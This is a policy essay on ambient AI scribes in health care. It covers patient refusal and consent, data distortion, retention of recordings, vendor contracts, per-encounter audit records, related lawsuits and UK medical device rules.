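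A promise to delete the audio may not satisfy a patient who objects to an AI scribe. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area. One had a patient who didn't want a sensitive matter recorded even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient objected to anyone else forming "an opinion or note on him". Some doctors in the study also dictated to their scribes after visits, so a doctor could leave a visit unrecorded and still dictate a summary of it to the same software. A refusal should cover AI drafting as well as recording, unless the patient says otherwise.

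Stopping a recording midway can also make the note inaccurate. If a patient stops it to talk about depression, the model may draft a note from the first half of the visit and write that the patient had no other concerns. The hospital should test the stop button, since users of Canvas's Hyperscribe reported being unable to stop a paused recording.

When a patient objects after being recorded, staff should ask whether anything in the note is wrong before deleting the audio, because it may be the only evidence of what the patient said.

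A patient's standing refusal of AI transcription belongs in the booking system, beside their preferred language, where staff will see it before the visit. In the clinical notes, it could look like a comment on the patient's character.

### Writing the note another way

Typing during the visit is the simplest alternative, but it takes the doctor's eyes off the patient. One Toronto doctor told Huang's team that mental health patients sometimes feel unheard while the doctor types. Typing or dictating afterwards avoids this but relies on memory. Dictation software may also send the doctor's voice to an outside company, so a patient who objects to that needs a typed note. A human scribe is expensive and puts another person in the room, which could be worse for a patient with an embarrassing problem.

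The alternatives to AI transcription take more time on hospital wards. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, interviewed ten junior doctors in Ireland after simulated ward rounds with an AI scribe. One said a complex discharge summary can take 30 minutes or more, and a doctor may have three or four patients to discharge in a day. Writing all of the summaries by hand could take two hours.

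Another doctor, who has a hearing impairment, described the scribe as "another set of ears". If a patient refuses the scribe, that doctor loses help with hearing as well as with note-taking. The hospital should offer the doctor other help, such as a colleague who takes notes, instead of overriding the patient's refusal.

Some clinics may no longer have a working alternative to the AI scribe, because their templates are out of date, they have cancelled their dictation licences, and their new doctors have never written a full note. Such a clinic can't honestly promise that refusing the scribe won't affect care. Sending patients elsewhere is unfair to those who have no other doctor within reach or within their insurer's network. A deployer should have to show that one alternative works before it launches the scribe, and clinicians should write a few notes without AI every month to keep up the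 skill.

### How many patients refuse, and who they are

Observed refusal rates are low, at under 0.5% in the Kaiser Permanente report that Lawrence and colleagues cite, but patients who don't refuse may still be reluctant. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, a Stanford survey of 2,202 patients after visits with a scribe, 1,620 (73.6%) wanted their clinician to use it again and 416 (18.9%) did not. Few if any of those 416 would count as refusals in a hospital's statistics, because their visits had already been recorded. The share could differ elsewhere, since six in ten respondents were 70 or older and people who answer surveys may have stronger opinions than those who don't.

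There is little evidence on which patients refuse AI transcription. Yazdany's workshop slides summarise a UCSF finding, by Ostrer and colleagues, that scribe use "does not vary by patient". This is reassuring about access, but use depends on clinicians' choices as well as on whether patients agree. Refusal rates could therefore differ between groups even if rates of use are similar, especially for sensitive subjects that arise across ages and ethnicities.

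Use of AI scribes varies in some places. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* covers 10,344 emergency visits at Stanford, 18.2% of them with a scribe. The median age of patients was 38 in visits with a scribe and 41 in the others. This may simply reflect the cases in which doctors chose to use the scribe.

The closest data on recorded consent come from cameras, which are more intrusive than scribes in some ways. In *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital*, acceptance was very high overall, but Black patients had lower odds of accepting than White patients after adjustment for other characteristics. Age made no difference in the main analysis, but older patients were more likely to accept when the researchers excluded patients with no clear yes or no on file. A hospital that records a missing answer as a refusal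 could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about who objects.

### How refusals distort quality data

Error rates cover only visits that use an AI scribe, so they can fall when patients refuse it for visits where it makes more errors. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 visits a month, and the scribe makes serious errors in 10% of the 100 sensitive visits and 2% of the other 900. That is 28 notes with serious errors, or 2.8%. If half the patients with sensitive visits start refusing, the monitored rate falls to 2.4% (23 of 950 notes), even though the software hasn't changed.

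Clinicians can cause the same distortion by not offering the scribe. One doctor in Huang's study usually doesn't mention it in very sensitive appointments if it would be new to the patient. This may be kind, but those visits never enter the data, and the patients don't get to choose.

Comparisons between AI notes and other notes are also less reliable, because the other notes may come from harder visits. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, a study of more than 20,000 notes, acknowledges that unmeasured differences in patients or in clinicians' acceptance of scribes could have affected its results.

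A hospital can reduce the problem by recording why a visit had no scribe: the patient refused it, the patient stopped it, the clinician didn't offer it, or the software failed. It should publish these counts beside the error rate. To judge the scribe's effect on care, it should compare all visits in clinics that have the scribe, including those where patients refused it, with all visits in similar clinics that don't have it.

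### What "no penalty" requires

Patients may abandon a refusal even when nobody turns them away. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies*, discuss a fictional patient who wants to ask a new doctor about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms. The patient has declined recording on a form, which states that this won't interfere with care. At the clinic, the medical assistant remarks that "most patients consent". The doctor explains that they rely on the tool and asks whether the patient has a specific concern. The patient then agrees to be recorded and never asks about the drugs.

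Both employees made the patient justify a decision the patient had already made, though neither threatened anything. Gerke and Simon point out that a patient in this position may fear being labelled difficult. Staff shouldn't ask for a reason or mention what other patients do. The California guide suggests a better answer: "No problem at all. We'll continue without the recording."

*What AI scribes mean for Cleveland patients* (Hack, 2026) reports that hospitals in the city promote scribes as giving doctors more time with patients. Eric Boose of the Cleveland Clinic told KFF Health News that patients can ask to pause the scribe at any point, especially to discuss something sensitive. Patients who decline the scribe will probably have a clinician who takes notes manually. However, a patient who hears that the scribe gives doctors more time may conclude that refusing it means less time with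 the doctor.

Patients who refuse an AI scribe unavoidably lose some of its benefits, and they may have to accept more typing by their doctor. In a Singapore study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, 27 of 39 surveyed patients agreed that their doctor focused on them more with the scribe. A longer wait, a shorter visit or an irritated doctor is a penalty for refusing, which the clinic can prevent by allowing time for refusals.

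The time needed is small. The Wisconsin trial's saving works out to about two minutes per patient, so a refusal might cost a doctor two minutes, or perhaps five if the doctor is out of practice. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day:

| Share of patients who refuse | Refusals per day | Extra time at 2 minutes each | Extra time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (upper limit at Kaiser) | 0.1 | 0.2 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
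| 5% (example) | 1 | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 18.9% (if every reluctant Stanford patient refused) | 3.8 | 8 minutes | 19 minutes |

One free 20-minute slot a day would, on average, cover even the last row. A clinic that can't spare that slot has probably used all the time the scribe saved for extra appointments.

Explaining the scribe can take more time than using it saves. A doctor at a rural walk-in clinic told Huang's team that introducing it to a new patient took two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute visit. A patient who listens for five minutes and then refuses could lose half of a short appointment. This is another reason to send the details beforehand and let patients refuse before they arrive.

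Measuring penalties for refusal is harder. If visit lengths have a standard deviation of eight minutes, a hospital needs about 125 refusals to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-minute difference in average length between those visits and a much larger group of recorded visits. At Kaiser's refusal rate, collecting that many refusals would take at least 25,000 visits. Patients who refuse may also have more complicated problems, so they could get less time than they need even if their visits are as long as recorded ones. The hospital should also ask these patients directly whether they were penalized for refusing. The thresholds below are examples.

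| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Responsible | The clinic manager provides time and a working alternative; the clinician stops the recording; the vendor deletes audio when the deployer tells it to |
| Measure | Waiting times and visit lengths after refusals, compared with similar visits; a short survey of patients who refused; any recording made after a refusal |
| Threshold | Waits more than two minutes longer or visits more than two minutes shorter; more than 5% of patients report pressure; one recording after a refusal |
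| Action | Change the schedule or retrain staff within ten working days; tell the patient about a wrongful recording the same day and offer to delete it |
| Evidence | The time of each refusal or stop, who entered it, how the clinician wrote the note, and the vendor's confirmation of deletion |

### Patients who can't easily refuse

*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes consent procedures as an unresolved problem for emergency patients, who may be intubated, confused or close to death. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital network, records patients' conversations with nurses, including in emergency rooms, unless the patient opts out. 404 Media's *Mayo Clinic is Using AI to Listen to Emergency Room Visits* reports that at least some patients probably don't know they are being recorded. Patients who are unconscious or unaware of the recording can't opt out.

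The best argument for recording an emergency is that staff can't type while their hands are busy. Where the law allows this, a hospital could record if the AI scribe would help that patient's care, then tell the patient after recovery and offer to delete the audio. Otherwise a colleague can take notes. The same approach suits patients who lack capacity for other reasons, once staff have made the checks that NHS England requires. If a patient with dementia becomes distressed about the phone on the desk, the clinician should treat that as a refusal.

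Parents normally decide for young children. An older child should be able to refuse the scribe even if a parent has agreed, because the child can still be treated without it. Clinicians should also ask again for permission to record when a parent leaves the room. A teenager who accepted recording for a sore throat may not want a conversation about contraception recorded, particularly if the parent can read the record online.

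If a relative in the room objects to being recorded, the patient can choose to continue without the relative or without the scribe. California's consent law prohibits recording over the relative's objection. Relatives who aren't present can't object when the patient talks about them. Huang and colleagues observed that patients who came alone made casual remarks about family members, and the scribes recorded these as clinical findings. The clinician has to remove such details during review.

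An interpreter's voice is on the recording too, so the interpreter needs to agree to being recorded. If the patient also agrees, the original-language audio may later be the only proof that the interpreter, and then the scribe, got something wrong. Patients who need interpreters are therefore at greater risk than most when a hospital deletes recordings or won't let patients hear them.

### Psychotherapy

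Kaiser Permanente's therapists, like its doctors, can use its scribe, but they must obtain consent before recording a session. Several therapists told The Markup (*Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, 2026) that the consent process doesn't cover how long recordings last, where they are stored or who has access, partly because Kaiser hasn't given therapists this information.

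Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker at Kaiser in Oakland, doesn't use the scribe. As a union steward, she represents colleagues under investigation for late notes. She said managers often recommend the scribe to these colleagues as a way to save time and avoid discipline. She considers this coercive. Kaiser's medical group has said it introduced the tool after careful review and that patients and doctors received it well.

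Marcucci-Morris also sits on a union bargaining committee, so she has a stake in the dispute, and a few interviews can't show how common the pressure is. Still, the problem she describes would undermine patients' choice, because a therapist who risks discipline for late notes has a personal reason to hope the patient consents, and the patient may notice.

Recording therapy may have benefits as well as risks. The Toronto doctor whose patients disliked typing also found that mental health patients felt more heard when a scribe took the notes. But over a third of Lawrence's patients expected to censor themselves about mental health if a scribe was running, and therapy depends on what patients are willing to say. The scribe should be off by default in therapy, and using it in these sessions should require a separate decision. Managers should set caseloads that therapists can handle without it.

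### Seeing and correcting the note

Patients can catch errors that clinicians miss, such as a wrongly recorded penicillin allergy. In the Watford survey by Kathiramalai and colleagues, 17 patients said that being able to review notes would make them more comfortable with a scribe, second only to assurances about data protection. UC Davis Health (2025) lets patients read their notes and suggest corrections.

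In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA gives patients the right to see and request changes to their "designated record set", which broadly means the records used to make decisions about them. This includes the signed note, whether or not the clinician used AI to write it.

A correction request may concern what happened in the visit or what the clinician concluded from it. If a note records that a patient drinks every day and she says she told the doctor "every Sunday", the recording can show which is right. If she instead disagrees with a diagnosis of alcohol dependence, which the recording can't resolve, the clinician may keep the diagnosis but should add her objection to the record, where later readers will see it.

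Recordings at UC Davis are deleted within ten days, so a patient who first reads the note two weeks after the visit has lost the best evidence for checking it. Gerke and Simon warn that if a recording is destroyed before anyone has properly checked the transcript, clinicians may have only their memory to find errors. A hospital should release the note promptly, tell the patient how long the recording will be kept, and stop its deletion as soon as the patient disputes the note. Someone other than the treating clinician should then check the disputed passage.

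Gerke and Simon also recommend telling patients why corrections matter without making them feel responsible for catching errors. Many patients won't read the note, and some can't. The hospital should count confirmed corrections as errors in its monitoring.

### The Washington ruling on recordings

An AI scribe was running during Gail Renee Raphael's last appointment with her primary care doctor, a telehealth visit in March 2026. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes her attempt to obtain the recording, which led to a lawsuit in Washington State. The judge in *Raphael v. Mantei* ruled that she had no right to it. The American Medical Association called the decision one of the first of its kind in the country and reported the judge's reasoning that the audio served an administrative purpose and was similar to handwritten notes.

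A recording is somewhat like the reminders doctors have long jotted down, used to write a proper note and then thrown away. Other clinicians rely on the signed note. A recording may also include a relative who never agreed to give the patient a copy. If patients could get every recording, some clinics might delete the audio sooner, leaving less evidence for checking errors.

But a recording contains the patient's own words, so it can prove that the doctor's note is wrong. Handwritten notes seldom can, because they contain only what the doctor chose to write down. Washington's medical records law also supports the case for access: in *RCW 70.02.005*, the state legislature found that patients need their health care information "as a matter of fairness", partly so that they can correct inaccurate or incomplete information. This finding doesn't by itself create a right to audio, but a patient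 who can't hear the recording may be unable to show that a correction is needed.

Patient access could be a harder question for therapy recordings. The Washington State Legislature defines mental health records as "all information and records compiled, obtained, or maintained" while providing mental health services. A recording of a therapy session seems to fit that definition, although other parts of the law might still limit a patient's access to it.

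The ruling is one judge's decision under one state's law and doesn't settle what HIPAA requires, so hospitals still have to decide how to classify their recordings. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance considerations and practical guidance for deploying AI scribes in healthcare* advises them to state in their policies whether audio and draft transcripts belong to the designated record set.

A hospital could also go beyond what the law requires by letting a patient who disputes the note listen to the relevant passage while the recording still exists, with a member of staff and, if needed, an interpreter. The patient could then check the note against their own words without the hospital having to release a copy of what everyone else said.

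## Recordings, vendors and the evidence kept

A hospital can play a disputed passage to a patient only while the audio exists. The retention period depends on the vendor's settings and its contract with the hospital.

### Where the data goes after a visit

During a visit, the phone sends audio to the vendor, which may pass it to subcontractors such as the company that runs its servers or supplies its language model. The systems store the transcript, the draft, the final note, and logs of times and settings. The vendor may also keep a de-identified copy, with names and other identifying details removed. The final note stays in the medical record for years, but the rest can be deleted within days or kept indefinitely.

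CHAI reports that vendors keep audio for between zero and about 90 days, and transcripts from seven days to "never delete". Some don't disclose their retention practices. UCLA Health keeps its files for 14 days, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, while Microsoft stores files from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90 days.

Official advice on retention also varies. Atiku (2026) compared 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes in *Regulating the drafting fiction*. Manitoba tells providers to set retention to 30 days, while NHS Scotland wants automatic deletion unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep the data. NHS England allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless they need these records to monitor the tool.

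Goodman and Morgan, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, give their impression that most American hospitals, and perhaps all of them, delete transcripts once the note is final. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient blog's summary of their essay, explains that hospitals haven't published their policies, so the claim rests on conversations with colleagues and in professional networks. Many hospitals never receive the audio. A vendor that keeps de-identified copies can therefore have a better archive of a hospital's consultations than the hospital does.

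De-identification is also less reliable for speech than for text. Ontario's privacy commissioner, whose guidance Atiku quotes, warns that it may be "virtually impossible to de-identify" voice recordings, because software can recognise a speaker. Even a transcript without names might identify a patient through a combination of details, such as a rare cancer and an unusual occupation.

### The case against Dayton Children's Hospital

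The federal lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital concerns what Abridge allegedly did with its copies. WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reported on 27 November that the plaintiff, a mother identified as Jane Doe, alleges in a 52-page complaint that the tool was "listening, capturing, and preserving every word spoken in the room" without the family's knowledge.

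According to Van Alstin, the complaint also alleges that the recordings went to Abridge's servers, where product development turned families' private disclosures into "raw materials" for AI. Doe's two children received mental health services, among other care, and the family used the emergency room. She wants the court to award damages and stop the hospital from using the scribe.

These are allegations, and the hospital strongly disputes them. Van Alstin writes that the case already has class-action status, but WHIO reports only that a class action was filed, and judges normally don't decide whether to certify a class until much later.

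The hospital describes the technology it uses as secure and HIPAA-compliant. That could be true even if Abridge trained on data from the visits. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from CHAI and the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, explains that HIPAA's requirements for protected information no longer apply to properly de-identified data. Michael Turken, a doctor at UCSF, told The Star in *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026) that some contracts may let vendors train on anonymised data. The important evidence in Dayton will probably be the contract, the form of any data that reached Abridge's developers, and what staff told parents.

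Whatever the court rules, a hospital has to decide before the first recording whether recordings may be used to train AI models, because deleting a file later doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

### What deletion protects and what it destroys

The longer a hospital or vendor keeps recordings, the more of them a thief could steal. A hospital that records 4,000 visits a month holds about 1,900 recordings if it deletes each after 14 days, 12,000 if it waits 90 days, and 144,000 after three years if it never deletes any. Many will include relatives' voices or stories about people who weren't in the room.

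Hospitals also worry about being sued. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* warns that a verbatim transcript creates legal risk if it differs from the final note. According to IPCSG, hospitals keep transcripts long enough for clinicians to edit their notes, then destroy them before a patient's lawyer would typically file a case.

An investigator needs to be able to find differences between the conversation and the note. In the tacrolimus case from Yazdany's *AI and the Clinical Note*, the doctor noticed the scribe's mistake. If she had signed the note and the patient had kept taking the drug, the record would have supported the wrong instruction, and without the audio, the only evidence against it would have been one person's memory.

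Omissions are even harder to prove. Goodman and Morgan describe a hypothetical patient whose back pain feels "like fire", hurts to the touch and doesn't get worse with movement. The AI's note lists "musculoskeletal back pain" and a plan for physical therapy. The patient's words might have suggested shingles without a rash, but the note gives a reader no reason to suspect it.

Keeping the transcript and deleting the audio would solve this case, but not one in which the software misheard the patient. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) accepts that deleting the audio promptly is best for privacy, but points out that this prevents any later check of the transcript. Audio also has limits as evidence. It can show that nobody mentioned an examination, but the doctor may have listened to the patient's chest in silence.

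Deleting a recording may not even protect the hospital, because patients increasingly record visits on their own phones, and a hospital that has destroyed its copy has nothing to compare with theirs. Misrai's team adds that a transcript can help a doctor whose reasoning followed the guidelines.

### Keeping some of the recordings

A hospital can keep some recordings and delete the rest. The figures below assume 4,000 recorded visits a month, and the retention periods are examples.

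| Arrangement | Recordings held at any time | Use in a dispute about one visit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all audio for 30 days | 4,000 | Good, if someone objects within 30 days |
| Keep a random sample of 100 visits a month for 90 days, with the patients' consent | 300 | Poor, since it includes only one visit in 40 |
| Stop deletion when someone reports an incident | Disputed visits only | Good, if the audio still exists |
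| Give an independent body an encrypted copy of everything for a year | 48,000 | Good for a year |

Misrai and colleagues suggest keeping audio until the clinician has validated the transcript, or for a short fixed period that allows sampling. Deleting it at validation would be too early for a patient who first reads the note two weeks later. A 30-day period would give that patient another two weeks to object.

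The hospital should pick visits for the random sample, which it uses to measure error rates, as they happen. If it deletes audio after 14 days and waits until the end of a 30-day month to draw the sample, the recordings from the first 16 days will already be gone. Patients who consent to longer storage may also differ from those who don't, so the hospital should compare the two groups' ages, languages and types of visit.

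Pausing deletion after an incident takes little extra work, and English hospitals need to be able to do it anyway. Under the UK GDPR, patients can ask for copies of any audio and transcripts the organisation still holds, and NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion as soon as a request arrives. The vendor and its subcontractors have to pause deletion too. But the pause can come too late. If a penicillin allergy is left out of the record and the patient has a reaction six months later, the audio and transcript will already have been deleted.

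Independent custody would prevent a hospital or vendor from destroying inconvenient evidence, but it creates the largest store of recordings and adds another organisation that thieves could target. It makes more sense only for the sample and the disputed visits. Misrai's team proposes a related safeguard, in which a body outside the clinicians' line management audits transcripts that use codes instead of patients' names. It would review a random sample weighted by clinical risk, plus visits that meet set warning criteria. Clinicians could contest its findings, and managers couldn't use them for discipline without due process. This is a policy argument with little evidence so far, and the team concedes that doctors who expect an audit might start talking for the auditor's benefit.

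Goodman and Morgan also suggest that transcripts a hospital keeps strictly for quality improvement may be shielded from lawsuits. Washington State's records law has a similar exception to patients' right of access. Henry, in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, quotes it as covering information that is "solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes". The judge in *Raphael v. Mantei* relied on the exception for administrative purposes. A hospital might find it harder to argue that its recordings are "solely" for such purposes if it also lets its vendor use them to develop products.

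Such a shield would encourage hospitals to keep evidence, but it could stop injured patients from using that evidence. A fairer rule would protect the audit's overall findings but let patients use the recordings of their own visits.

The best arrangement for most hospitals is probably to keep all audio for 30 days, keep the sample for longer, and stop deletion immediately after any complaint. The hospital in the example would hold about 4,200 recordings, 65% fewer than if it kept everything for 90 days, but it would still have no audio for harm that appears months later.

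### What the contract should contain

The hospital can enforce these periods only if the vendor has agreed to them. In the United States, a vendor that handles patients' information for a hospital needs a business associate agreement, which contractually requires it to keep that information confidential. *From Algorithm to Exam Room* notes that some vendors say their models don't learn from patient data, while others want to use the recordings to improve their systems.

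CHAI makes approval conditional on a contract that prohibits training on clinical data unless the deployer explicitly agrees. "Training" needs a broad definition, or a vendor could argue that testing a new model or using de-identified copies doesn't count. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend listing every permitted use, prohibiting attempts to re-identify patients, and settling who may make money from the data. The deployer's approval doesn't replace the patient's. Saskatchewan's privacy commissioner warns of "function creep", in which a vendor's product gradually does more with the same data. The commissioner also found that many Canadian scribe contracts follow a federal privacy law instead of the province's.

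The same terms must bind subcontractors. CHAI asks for an inventory of who receives the data and where, with logs or audits showing that it stayed there.

Vendors need to give hospitals advance notice of model changes. A British testing centre cited by Atiku found that suppliers' accuracy was "not consistent over time" because the suppliers regularly update their algorithms. A contract could require 14 days' notice, a version number, a test copy that the hospital can run on its acceptance recordings, and the right to postpone the update. Vendors could release urgent security fixes immediately, with notice the same day. The hospital should also be free to publish results for individual products, which Reddy's team was not, so that other buyers can learn which scribes perform badly.

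Audit rights matter because a vendor's assurances are weak evidence. CHAI wants proof of the retention period, either in the contract or in an export of the actual settings, followed by periodic independent audits. A hospital can also test deletion itself by recording a fictional visit, waiting until the deletion date, and having an auditor search the systems and backups of the vendor and its subcontractors for any remaining copy.

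The contract should set a deadline, perhaps 24 hours, for the vendor to report a breach or a dangerous fault and identify the affected notes. Hospitals may have to explain themselves to a regulator. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* describes an Ontario hospital that reported a breach involving a transcription tool. The province's privacy commissioner sent the hospital recommendations and asked what it had done about them.

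Liability clauses should make the vendor pay for what it controls, such as unapproved training, secret copies and unannounced updates. NHS England warns that NHS organisations may still be liable to the patient whatever the contract says, though a clear contract can reduce their financial exposure. Buyers should also read the exclusions. Ontario advises caution if a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", since these usually include health care. CHAI reports that insurers are narrowing their coverage of AI, so a hospital should ask for proof that the vendor is insured for scribe errors.

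When the contract ends, the vendor should return the hospital's data in a usable format, delete its own copies and confirm this in writing. Receiving drafts and logs continuously is safer still for the hospital, because a bankrupt vendor may not be able to return anything.

A three-doctor clinic can't negotiate all this with a large company. Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health body, has pre-qualified nine scribe vendors, which saves small buyers some of the work, but Ontario still expects each provider to make its own checks. Atiku observes that a contract can't prove that a particular note recorded a patient's "no" correctly.

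### Who does what

Each duty below has one owner, because a task that four parties share is easy for all of them to neglect.

| Duty | Responsible | What the others do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm agreement before recording | Clinician | The vendor keeps the scribe off until the clinician enters it |
| Review and sign the note | Clinician | The deployer provides the time |
| Delete audio and transcripts on schedule | Vendor | The deployer sets the period and tests deletion |
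| Stop deletion after a complaint or incident | Deployer | The vendor acts within an hour; patients and clinicians can ask for it |
| Announce model changes | Vendor | The deployer repeats the acceptance test |
| Disclose subcontractors and data locations | Vendor | The deployer approves additions |
| Investigate and report incidents | Deployer | The clinician reports errors; the vendor supplies logs and a fix |
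| Store the per-encounter record | Deployer | The vendor sends its part automatically |
| Approve any use beyond the note | Oversight committee | The vendor applies; the deployer updates the patient notice |
| Control access to the audit sample | Oversight committee | Clinicians can contest findings |
| Return and delete data at the end of the contract | Vendor | The deployer checks that it has everything |

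The oversight committee should include patients and people who had no part in buying the AI scribe. If a small clinic can't form one, a neighbouring clinic or regional body could take its place.

### The per-encounter record

Two 2026 papers in *NEJM AI* provide much of the case for keeping a record of each visit. According to Misrai and colleagues, Anderson and co-authors described the legal exposure that consultation recordings create, and Gerke and Simon documented that vendors follow no common standard for retaining audio, transcripts and notes. CHAI cites Anderson's paper to support keeping evidence for every encounter, and Gerke and Simon's to support tracking where the data went.

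CHAI wants enough evidence to reconstruct the consent, review, deletion, privacy settings and software version for each encounter. The argument is that a policy describes what should happen at every visit, so it can't show what happened at the one in a complaint or lawsuit. If vendors differ and settings change, a hospital can't work that out afterwards from the product name. The table lists the evidence as fields and adds a few that earlier requirements depend on.

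| Field | Contents | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | Codes for the patient, clinician, visit and note | Which notes did a fault affect? |
| Consent | Who agreed, to which uses, when, who asked, and the version of the notice | Did the patient allow this use? |
| Recording | Times of each start, pause and stop | Did the scribe miss part of the visit, or record after a refusal? |
| Software | Versions of the speech and language models, template and safety settings | Did an update or template cause the error? |
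| Data handling | Servers and subcontractors used, and privacy settings | Who received the conversation? |
| Text | The draft and the final note | Did the AI or the clinician introduce the error? |
| Review | Who signed, with times of opening and signing | Did anyone have time to read it? |
| Retention | Deletion date, confirmation from the vendor, and any stop on deletion | Does the audio still exist, and should it? |
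| Later events | Corrections, complaints and incident numbers | Did the hospital repair the record? |

Suppose a patient has a reaction to penicillin six months after a visit, when the audio no longer exists. If the draft mentions the allergy and the final note doesn't, the clinician removed it. If neither mentions it and the clinician signed within 15 seconds, the hospital knows that the review was inadequate. It can also look for the same omission in other notes produced by that software version. But without the audio, it can't tell whether the patient ever mentioned the allergy.

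CHAI also asks for the record to be tamper-evident, meaning that any later alteration leaves a trace. One method gives each entry a code calculated from its own text and the previous entry's code:

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, *h*ᵢ is its code, and H is a hash function. A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single letter of the text changes. Altering Monday's consent entry would change its code and every code after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the hospital should send the latest one to an outside organisation every day.

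Such a record can protect a hospital in court by showing that staff asked for consent and doctors reviewed their notes properly. Without it, a hospital that did both has little evidence to prove it. Hospital lawyers may object that the record can also help the other side, for example if it shows that nobody asked for consent or that a doctor signed 20 notes in five minutes. The record also creates a privacy risk, because it contains two versions of the note and a detailed log of each doctor's working habits. Access should be as strict as for the medical record, and managers shouldn't be able to browse signing times to rank their staff.

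To test whether a hospital's records are usable, the oversight committee could pick 50 visits at random every three months and ask staff to reconstruct each one within a working day. If any recording had been kept past its deletion date, or more than one record had a missing field, the deployer and vendor would have to find the cause within ten working days. Even if all 50 pass, up to about 6% of the hospital's records could still be incomplete, so the committee should combine its results over the year.

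## Which legal rules apply

A hospital can write most of these requirements into its policies and contracts, but they protect only that hospital's patients. A law could bind every vendor and deployer. Medical device law has the most detailed safety rules, but whether it covers an AI scribe depends largely on what the vendor says the product is for.

### Intended purpose and device status

A product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. In Great Britain, the intended purpose is the one given in the labelling, instructions and promotional materials, including websites and sales presentations. Being used in a hospital doesn't make a product a medical device. The MHRA gives the example of software that reproduces a medical text on screen. A doctor may use it to reach a diagnosis, but it isn't a device because it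 only displays the text.

Device status gives the vendor four main duties:

- register with the regulator and list the product
- hold evidence that the product is safe and does what the vendor claims
- monitor its performance after sale
- report serious incidents to the regulator, in Great Britain usually within 15 days.

Suppose an update makes an AI scribe omit penicillin allergies from its notes at 40 hospitals. If the scribe is legally a medical device, the vendor must investigate and report any serious harm, and the regulator can make the vendor act. If it isn't, a hospital may learn of the fault only if its contract requires the vendor to disclose it.

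A device's class determines how much outside checking it needs. In Great Britain, vendors of Class I (lowest-risk) devices declare their own compliance, while an independent approved body must certify devices in Class IIa and above. Requirements in the United States also increase with risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), every device maker must register, report adverse events and run a quality system, and makers of moderate-risk devices generally need a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. In the most common type of review, the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

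Neither country's device law sets a maximum number of hallucinations per note. The vendor has to justify the risks that remain, so a hospital would still need its own acceptance test even if the tool were regulated as a device.

### The UK guidance of July 2026

The MHRA published nine examples on 29 July 2026 to show which scribes are devices.

| What the product does | Device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
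| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Puts information into medication lists, order sets or similar forms for the clinician to confirm | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary, with details from the existing record | No |
| Offers "generated insights" that include possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
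| Only summarises, but the vendor claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment | Yes |
| Files the transcript and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |
| Drafts a report from dictation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | Yes |

Whether device law applies depends on whether the software records a clinical judgement or makes one. If a doctor says "type 2 diabetes", the software can suggest the matching code without falling under device law. If the patient mentions only thirst and frequent urination, and the software infers diabetes, it no longer fits the coding example.

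The summarising tool (Example 2) and the one with the marketing claim (Example 7) have the same function. Two hospitals could therefore run the same software and get the same errors, while only one vendor has to report serious incidents to the regulator. The claim could also put the second product in Class IIa, because the MHRA treats a claim to support a clinician in diagnostic tasks as one sign of "direct diagnosis".

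One reason to regulate vendors' claims is that a doctor who has read that a scribe "guides diagnosis" may trust its summary more. A vendor that makes such a promise should have evidence for it. But if the law depends on claims, a vendor can also avoid device law by rewriting its website, without making its notes more accurate.

The MHRA rejects general disclaimers such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the vendor implies a medical use elsewhere. Australian vendors seem to have relied heavily on such disclaimers. *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Australia's regulator examined 12 scribes and found that eight had medical device functions, but suppliers had registered none of those eight as devices.

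Hallucinations don't normally turn a product into a medical device. If a summarising tool invents a diagnosis of angina, it remains an ordinary product because the diagnosis wasn't part of its intended purpose. The MHRA still expects manufacturers to design against known hazards and to treat warnings as the last resort. A planned new feature can change a product's status, so manufacturers have to reconsider that status with every change. A summariser that wasn't a device when a hospital bought it could therefore become one after an update.

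### What changed for NHS buyers

According to the Royal College of Physicians, earlier NHS guidance required suppliers to have Class I medical device registration to appear on the NHS registry of self-certified scribe suppliers. The registry remains, but a scribe that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for review is no longer treated as a medical device.

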